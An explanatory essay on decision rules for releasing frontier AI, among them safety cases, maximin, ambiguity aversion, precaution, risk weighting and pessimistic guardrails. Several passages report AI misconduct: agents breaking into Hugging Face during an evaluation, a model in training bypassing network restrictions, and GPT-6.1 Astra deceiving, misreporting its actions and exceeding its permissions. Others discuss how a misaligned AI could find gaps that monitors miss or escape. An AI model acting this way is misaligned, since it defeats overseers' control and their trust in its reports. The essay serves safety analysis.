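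A safety case shares one weakness with the worst-case standard. It passes or fails one proposed action without comparing it with the alternatives. If the risk of releasing is 0.2% and the threshold is 0.1%, the company doesn't release. That is sensible when waiting is safer, but it could be a mistake if a competitor is about to release something with a risk of 2% and the company's own release would have prevented the competitor's. Companies have an interest in believing this about their competitors, which is a good reason for a regulator to keep the threshold anyway.

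### How developers justified their decisions in 2026

OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases in September 2026, after its agents had broken into the website Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

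The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process is supposed to work. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent risk assessment. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected training as soon as someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

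The search for holes is close to ARC's game, and the single veto resembles its alarm rule, since the most worried reviewer decides. But the reviewers judge the risk as a whole and don't have to veto a run just because they can imagine a world in which it goes wrong. If they vetoed runs on that basis, none would ever start. The plan for pausing is stricter, since one serious flaw in the argument is enough to stop training, even if nobody knows how likely it is to cause harm. This makes sense because people can reverse a pause after looking into the flaw.

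OpenAI had already introduced a similar rule for alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams responsible are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like Christiano's standard, this rule puts the burden of proof on the case for safety.

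The rule is also easy to defend with probabilities. Suppose one alert in 200 is real, a needless pause does 1 point of harm, and letting a real violation continue does 1,000. Pausing for all 200 alerts does about 200 points of harm, while ignoring them does 1,000. The company can therefore act as if every alert were real while believing that almost none are. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, the same calculation would favor ignoring them, and the company would need better monitors. Monitoring also uses computing power, an estimated 20% of the amount used to run the models being watched, according to Help Net Security.

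The rule got an early test on September 20, when a model in training bypassed its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30 minutes started with the alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by a wide margin. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more safeguards.

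In August OpenAI had also held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved and gather more evidence of alignment. Under maximin, such evidence would matter only if it ruled out the bad world completely. OpenAI evidently expected weaker evidence to matter too.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Because the company can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment, it relies heavily on isolation during training. It trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It therefore plans for the possibility that alignment has failed, but it doesn't assume that every other layer has failed too, because then it would have no safe way to train any model.

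The clearest release decision of the year was OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI had observed these failures directly, so it didn't need to imagine a scenario in which the model would fail.

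Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision partly as a trade-off. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said developers have to find the right line between a model that stays within its task and one that gives up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier versions but "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorization and on honest reports of its work. Jain added that the bar is extremely high for models OpenAI ships to users.

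A model can pass this bar despite some failures. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, although it considered the model's cybersecurity abilities "critical". Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor the delayed model would have passed a strict worst-case standard. OpenAI distinguished between them by how often and how seriously they misbehaved. The delay also caused relatively little disruption, because customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra.

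Anthropic expressed its conclusions in degrees in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It judged the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be very low but not completely negligible. It had moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4, the report's main subject, had no consistent dangerous goals, and moderate confidence that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Two moderate assurances can together provide a stronger one. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. The errors may not be independent, though, because a model that was good at hiding its abilities might also be good at hiding its goals.

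This is reasoning from likelihood, and it's more informative than a pass or fail. But "very low" is too vague to use in a calculation. It could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, only the smaller one might be acceptable. There is also an option between release and delay, which Anthropic used for Claude Mythos. ITPro notes that the company offered the model only to approved organizations. That option adds a row to the table, and a company that thinks only in terms of passing and failing could easily overlook it.

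In all these cases the developer filled in the table itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't make such a decision. The choice of rule doesn't answer this objection, because the result depends on the scores. Suppose the company would bear only part of the damage in the hard world and therefore scored a release with A at 40 there instead of 0. Delay would then be no better than A in any world, and maximin, minimax regret and expected value would all favor a release.

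## When acting on the worst case is justified

OpenAI and Anthropic based their 2026 decisions on how likely their models were to misbehave. Acting on the worst case is more reasonable when an opponent is choosing the bad outcome, when nobody knows the probabilities, or when the worst outcome is so bad that gains elsewhere can't make up for it.

### An opponent who looks for the gap

Suppose a company runs an AI that attacks either its payment system or its backups every night, and its one inspector can check only one of them. An attack on the system she checks fails. An attack on the other does 30 points of damage if it hits payments and 10 if it hits backups. So far, half the attacks have hit each system, so she expects an average of 5 points of damage a night if she checks payments and 15 if she checks backups. She therefore always checks payments. If the AI notices this, it will always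 attack the backups, and the damage will rise to 10 points a night.

She does better by choosing at random each night, with a three-in-four chance of checking payments. An attack on payments then succeeds a quarter of the time and an attack on the backups three-quarters of the time, and both do 7.5 points of damage on average. The AI can't raise that figure, and no other policy guarantees her a lower one. Game theorists call this the minimax choice. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a solution like this. The opponent here sets the probabilities in response to the inspector's policy, so critics' complaint that worst-case rules ignore probabilities has less force.

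Shlegeris expects that if ten smart people checked a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI would find one they miss. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that it isn't reassuring if only a small fraction of the possible actions would be devastating. Suppose the AI has a million options, ten of which are devastating and would get past the reviewers. If it chose at random, the chance of disaster would be one in 100,000. If it is searching for those ten and can recognize them, the chance is close to 1. Blocking nine of the ten would cut the risk from random choice by 90% but barely change the risk from search.

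Training is different because it doesn't search for a misaligned AI. Shlegeris says that if half of the AIs training might produce were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. An earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued that more paths lead to a deceptive AI than to a robustly aligned one. He reads that argument as a claim about how common the bad results are, and thinks people should settle it by arguing about the actual proportions.

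A company has to consider both stages:

risk = (chance that training produces a misaligned AI) × (chance that such an AI gets past the safeguards).

If an AI has a 2% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned AI has a 90% chance of getting past a company's safeguards, the overall risk is 1.8%. A training method that makes misaligned AIs ten times rarer cuts this risk to 0.18%, even though the method can still fail. Closing nine out of ten gaps in the safeguards might achieve almost nothing, because a misaligned AI could use the remaining gap. So the company can design its safeguards for the worst case and still judge its training method by how often it fails.

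"How common" has to mean how often training would produce such an AI, because training selects for high scores. The SmartVault's human simulator might be rare among all possible reporters, but it scores at least as well as an honest one, so training could still favor it. The two stages can also overlap, because a misaligned AI that comes to understand its situation during training may try to influence the rest of the process. Shlegeris expects such an AI to wait until the developers release it onto the internet. He gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the possibility that an AI becomes superintelligent during training and escapes an isolated computer using unknown physics. The model that got around OpenAI's network restrictions in September 2026 was still in training and did so without unknown physics. Whatever that model's motives were, companies can't wait until release to put defenses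 in place.

Yudkowsky takes worst-case reasoning further than almost anyone else. He borrows the term "security mindset" from computer security, where it means the habit of asking how any system could be made to fail. In a 2017 dialogue he contrasts it with ordinary paranoia. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file of users' passwords in case someone steals it. Someone with the security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check a password but not to recover it, so she doesn't have to assume that an encryption key will stay secret. Yudkowsky wants AI developers to look for designs with a short, strong argument for safety and few assumptions, rather than patch one imagined failure after another.

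Worst-case evaluation is useful even when nobody is hostile, because a strong search for almost anything can find gaps that would not have turned up by chance. In Christiano's human-ratings scheme, the AI searches only for highly rated videos, but the search still leads to faked footage.

But security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker can and can't do, because no design would survive an attacker with unlimited powers. An AI's interests may also partly overlap with its developers', for example if both would lose from a fight, and then minimax can be too cautious. Most importantly, the AI is an opponent only if training has made it one. If the company thinks there's a 2% chance of that, it can assume that in those cases the AI will use any gap it finds, without assuming the same in the other 98%.

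### When nobody knows the probabilities

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described two choices that have troubled decision theorists ever since. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and you win $100 if its color is one you bet on. You first choose whether to bet on red or on black. You then choose whether to bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow".

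| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No assignment of probabilities gives both choices the higher expected value. Preferring red to black implies that black's probability is below a third, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that it is above a third. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people neither tend nor wish to follow Savage's conditions in such situations. Their choices are still deliberate and orderly, and a simple rule can describe them.

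Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a precise form. The chooser has a set *C* of probability assignments that she takes seriously. She works out each action's expected value under every assignment in the set, and picks the action *a* with the highest value of

the minimum over all *P* in *C* of Σ *P(w) R(a, w)*.

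In the urn, *C* contains every mixture from 0 to 60 black balls. The lowest expected winnings are $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so the rule chooses red. They are $66.67 for "black or yellow" and $33.33 for "red or yellow", so it chooses "black or yellow". These are the choices Ellsberg described.

If *C* contains a single assignment, the rule is the same as maximizing expected value. If *C* contains every possible assignment, including those certain of the worst world, it is the same as maximin. In most of the interesting cases, *C* contains more than one assignment but not all of them.

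Suppose the company is choosing between releasing with method A, releasing with method B and delaying. Its advisers' probabilities for the easy, mixed and hard worlds range from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the company takes every weighted average of these two sets seriously. Each action's expected value changes linearly between the two sets, so its lowest value is at one of them.

| Action | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end | Lowest |
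|---|---|---|---|
| Release with A | 81 | 34 | 34 |
| Release with B | 71.5 | 37 | 37 |
| Delay | 39 | 34 | 34 |

The company releases with B. Under maximin it would delay, because maximin treats the hard world as certain, though none of the advisers believes it is. Ambiguity aversion makes the company more cautious than the optimistic adviser, who would use A, but not as cautious as maximin requires.

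The rule also works better than maximin when one possible world is hopeless, meaning that every action scores 0 in it. If the company gives that world a probability of at most 5% and otherwise keeps the same odds, the lowest expected values become 32.3, 35.15 and 32.3, so B still ranks first. Under maximin, all three actions would tie at 0.

However, the result depends heavily on the most pessimistic estimate. If one more adviser puts the hard world at 80% and the company takes her seriously, the lowest expected values are 17, 23.5 and 32, and the company delays. The most optimistic estimate doesn't affect the choice in either case. A milder version of the rule takes a weighted average of each action's lowest and highest expected values. With the original advisers, the company would choose A under this version unless it gave the lowest values more than 76% of the weight.

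A second difficulty is that the rule can lead someone to abandon a plan she chose by following it. Suppose she bets on "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Red now has at least a one-in-three chance, while black may have none. If she applies the rule again to the updated probabilities, she'll want to switch to red. But that amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which she rejected at the start because it guaranteed only half as good a chance. She could stick to her original plan, but she would then need a rule that depends on more than the current probabilities.

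Defenders of expected value can also say that someone who knows nothing about the mix of black and yellow has no reason to favor either, and should give each a probability of a third. That's plausible for an urn, where the two colors are interchangeable, but much less plausible for a model that may be deceiving its developers, because honesty and deception aren't interchangeable in that way. The case for a range of probabilities is therefore stronger in AI than in Ellsberg's example, but the company still has to justify the range.

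### When the stakes are extreme

Environmental regulators have debated a similar problem for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. Under a well-known version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned the principle into a limited version of maximin in 2006. He kept Rawls's three conditions (untrustworthy probabilities, little interest in gains above the guaranteed minimum, and unacceptable outcomes from the other options) and added a fourth, that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

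Gardiner's everyday example of justifiably acting on the worst case is buying insurance. He thought climate change was a good candidate too, and that opponents of climate precaution were mostly disputing whether the conditions for it held. It is worth asking whether those conditions hold for releasing a powerful AI.

The condition about probabilities holds for some releases more than others. A company that releases a slightly better version of an existing model can measure how often the new version lies or exceeds its permissions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It has no such measurements for an AI that is far more capable than people and may behave differently once it can escape correction. Estimates for such an AI depend on arguments about how training generalizes, and well-informed people disagree widely.

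The outcomes of releasing such an AI could also be unacceptable, since they include people permanently losing control. But this condition is only useful if the worst outcome of the alternative is acceptable. The climate philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares two mistakes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions they turn out not to need. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the climate becomes barely survivable. The comparison would apply well to AI if delaying a release could at worst waste money and time. A single company can't guarantee that, because a less careful competitor may release something just as dangerous while it waits. A group of governments that could stop every developer would come much closer to guaranteeing it.

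The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that a principle forbidding anything that carries a possible risk forbids both acting and not acting. Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That answers Sunstein in principle, but a company still has to compare those dangers, and a counterexample to its training method doesn't help it do so.

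Caring little about further gains is the hardest condition to meet. A powerful AI might speed up medical research, which seriously ill people have good reason to care about. The economist Jonathan Aldred suggests a stricter reading, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Many people would count human extinction as such an outcome. But if avoiding even a tiny chance of extinction always came first, nobody could accept releasing any system, or delaying one if a worse system might be released instead. The condition is easier to meet for a short delay. People who would mind losing the benefits of AI forever might mind much less about getting them six months later if the delay seriously reduced the risk.

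Christiano's worlds don't automatically meet the realism condition either, because he puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a failure story implausible. David Resnik, who defends a different precautionary principle, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as coherence, precedent or a good analogy. He doesn't require the threat to be likely, and he allows that people might think a plausible threat almost impossible. A dishonest reporter arguably meets this standard, because researchers have found probes that tracked a fictional character's opinion instead of the truth, but a world that a breaker has just invented may not.

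The conditions may hold for a decision about whether to build an AI that nobody could correct, if the people deciding could make everyone else wait, but they hardly ever hold for a normal product release. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to the idea of one central principle. It sketches several precautionary practices in navigational systems that together fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule, and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. AI developers also use several practices at once, including staged release, monitoring and pauses after an alert, so they have options besides following maximin or taking no precautions.

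### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

There is also a middle way between maximin and expected value. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that what someone should do depends on how likely the outcomes are and how much she values them, but also on how she trades a good chance of something decent against a smaller chance of something much better. Buchak lets people weight worse outcomes more heavily, within reason.

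Her method starts with an action's worst score and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the probabilities. Suppose the hard world has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. Delay guarantees 30 points, with a 50% chance of 10 more, so it's worth

30 + 10 × 0.5² = 32.5.

Release with B guarantees 10 points, with a 50% chance of 65 more and a 25% chance of another 5 on top, so it's worth

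10 + 65 × 0.5² + 5 × 0.25² ≈ 26.6.

The company would therefore delay, although B has a higher expected value (43.75) than delaying (35). If the easy and mixed worlds are equally likely, the cautious company uses A when the probability of the hard world is below about 6%, uses B between 6% and 40%, and delays above 40%. A company that maximizes expected value would switch from A to B at 43% and from B to delaying at 65%.

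The size of the stakes matters more when people get only one try. Buchak compares a certain $4 with a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing. Someone who squares the probability of winning values one flip at $2.50 and takes the $4. Over a long series of flips, the average payoff is almost certain to be close to $5, so even she should prefer the flips. A company can similarly average out small mistakes over many releases, but not a catastrophe that prevents further releases.

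Buchak also argues that when we take risks for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should presume that they give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. She applies this to future generations and the climate. The same argument would apply to an AI company that takes risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them, and it's probably the best reason for such a company to be more cautious than its shareholders would like.

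In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this attitude is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion. The difference matters when evidence improves. A company that is cautious only because it distrusts its probabilities should relax as they become more precise, even if the hard world turns out to have a probability of exactly 20%. But if it is cautious because the bad outcomes matter so much, it still has a reason to be cautious.

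### AIs that follow a worst-case rule

Some researchers want to build this kind of caution into the AI, but an AI that imagines every possible disaster will never do anything. In earlier experiments, Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism hurt learning programs more than it helped them.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses probability to limit which disasters an agent considers. The paper's idealized agent starts with a large collection of world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold *β*. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

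Suppose there are four models with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16 and 0.04.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

If *β* is 0.75, only the first two models count and the agent tries the new plan. If *β* is 0.95, the third also counts and the agent prefers the familiar plan. If *β* is 0.99, all four count and both plans are worth 0 in the worst case. The agent then asks a mentor, who may be a person, to choose. It also asks, with some randomness, when it estimates that the mentor could do much better than its own pessimistic plan.

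Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event of a suitable kind that has never happened, a high enough *β* makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. This holds even if the designers didn't think to list the event. The proofs require the true world to be among the agent's models, and the calculations are far too large for a real computer, so the design is only theoretical.

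Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory for agents that can't model the whole world. A hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a stream is 0 and place no constraint on the others. Suppose the agent wins a point for each digit it guesses correctly, loses one for each mistake, and may pass. Over 100 digits, it can guarantee itself 50 points by guessing 0 on the predictable digits and passing on the rest, whatever they are.

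The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis, but it weights the hypotheses by their probabilities and adds up the results. A hypothesis under which every action has the same terrible worst case adds the same amount to each action's total, so it doesn't affect the choice. The theory also addresses the problem of changing plans in Ellsberg's urn. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it keeps a record of what its plan would have earned if the ball had been yellow, so it has no reason to switch to red.

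Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, add a guardrail around the agent without changing the agent itself. They compare the guardrail to a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of an action's harm could understate it, because the correct member might be in a pessimistic minority. If the committee uses the highest estimate instead, it can be sure of not underestimating the harm. However, some members' theories may be very improbable.

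The guardrail therefore ranks the theories from most to least probable. It divides each theory's probability by the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, and keeps the theory if the result is at least *α*. With the same four probabilities as before, the results are 1, 0.375, about 0.17 and 0.04. An *α* of 0.5 keeps only the first theory, 0.1 keeps three, and 0.02 keeps all four. The guardrail then blocks any action that is too dangerous according to at least one of the remaining theories.

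If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability, the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates the harm is at most *δ*. With a prior of 1% and an accepted error chance of 5%, *α* must be below 0.0005, and many very unlikely theories may then each be enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent chose between ten options up to 25 times, and an explosion killed it if a reward was too high. Over 10,000 rounds, an *α* close to 0 blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With an *α* close to 1, the guardrail blocked hardly anything and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. The experiment is small, but it gives no sign that a moderate worst-case rule beats ordinary probabilities in practice, whatever its advantage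 in theory.

All three designs use probabilities to decide which worlds to consider or how much weight to give them, so they depend on how good those probabilities are. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, so nobody yet knows how much useful work the guardrail would prevent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behavior. A real guardrail would also have to estimate harm with a neural network, which makes mistakes, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find them. An estimate that is accurate for most actions could then be wrong for the ones the agent chooses.
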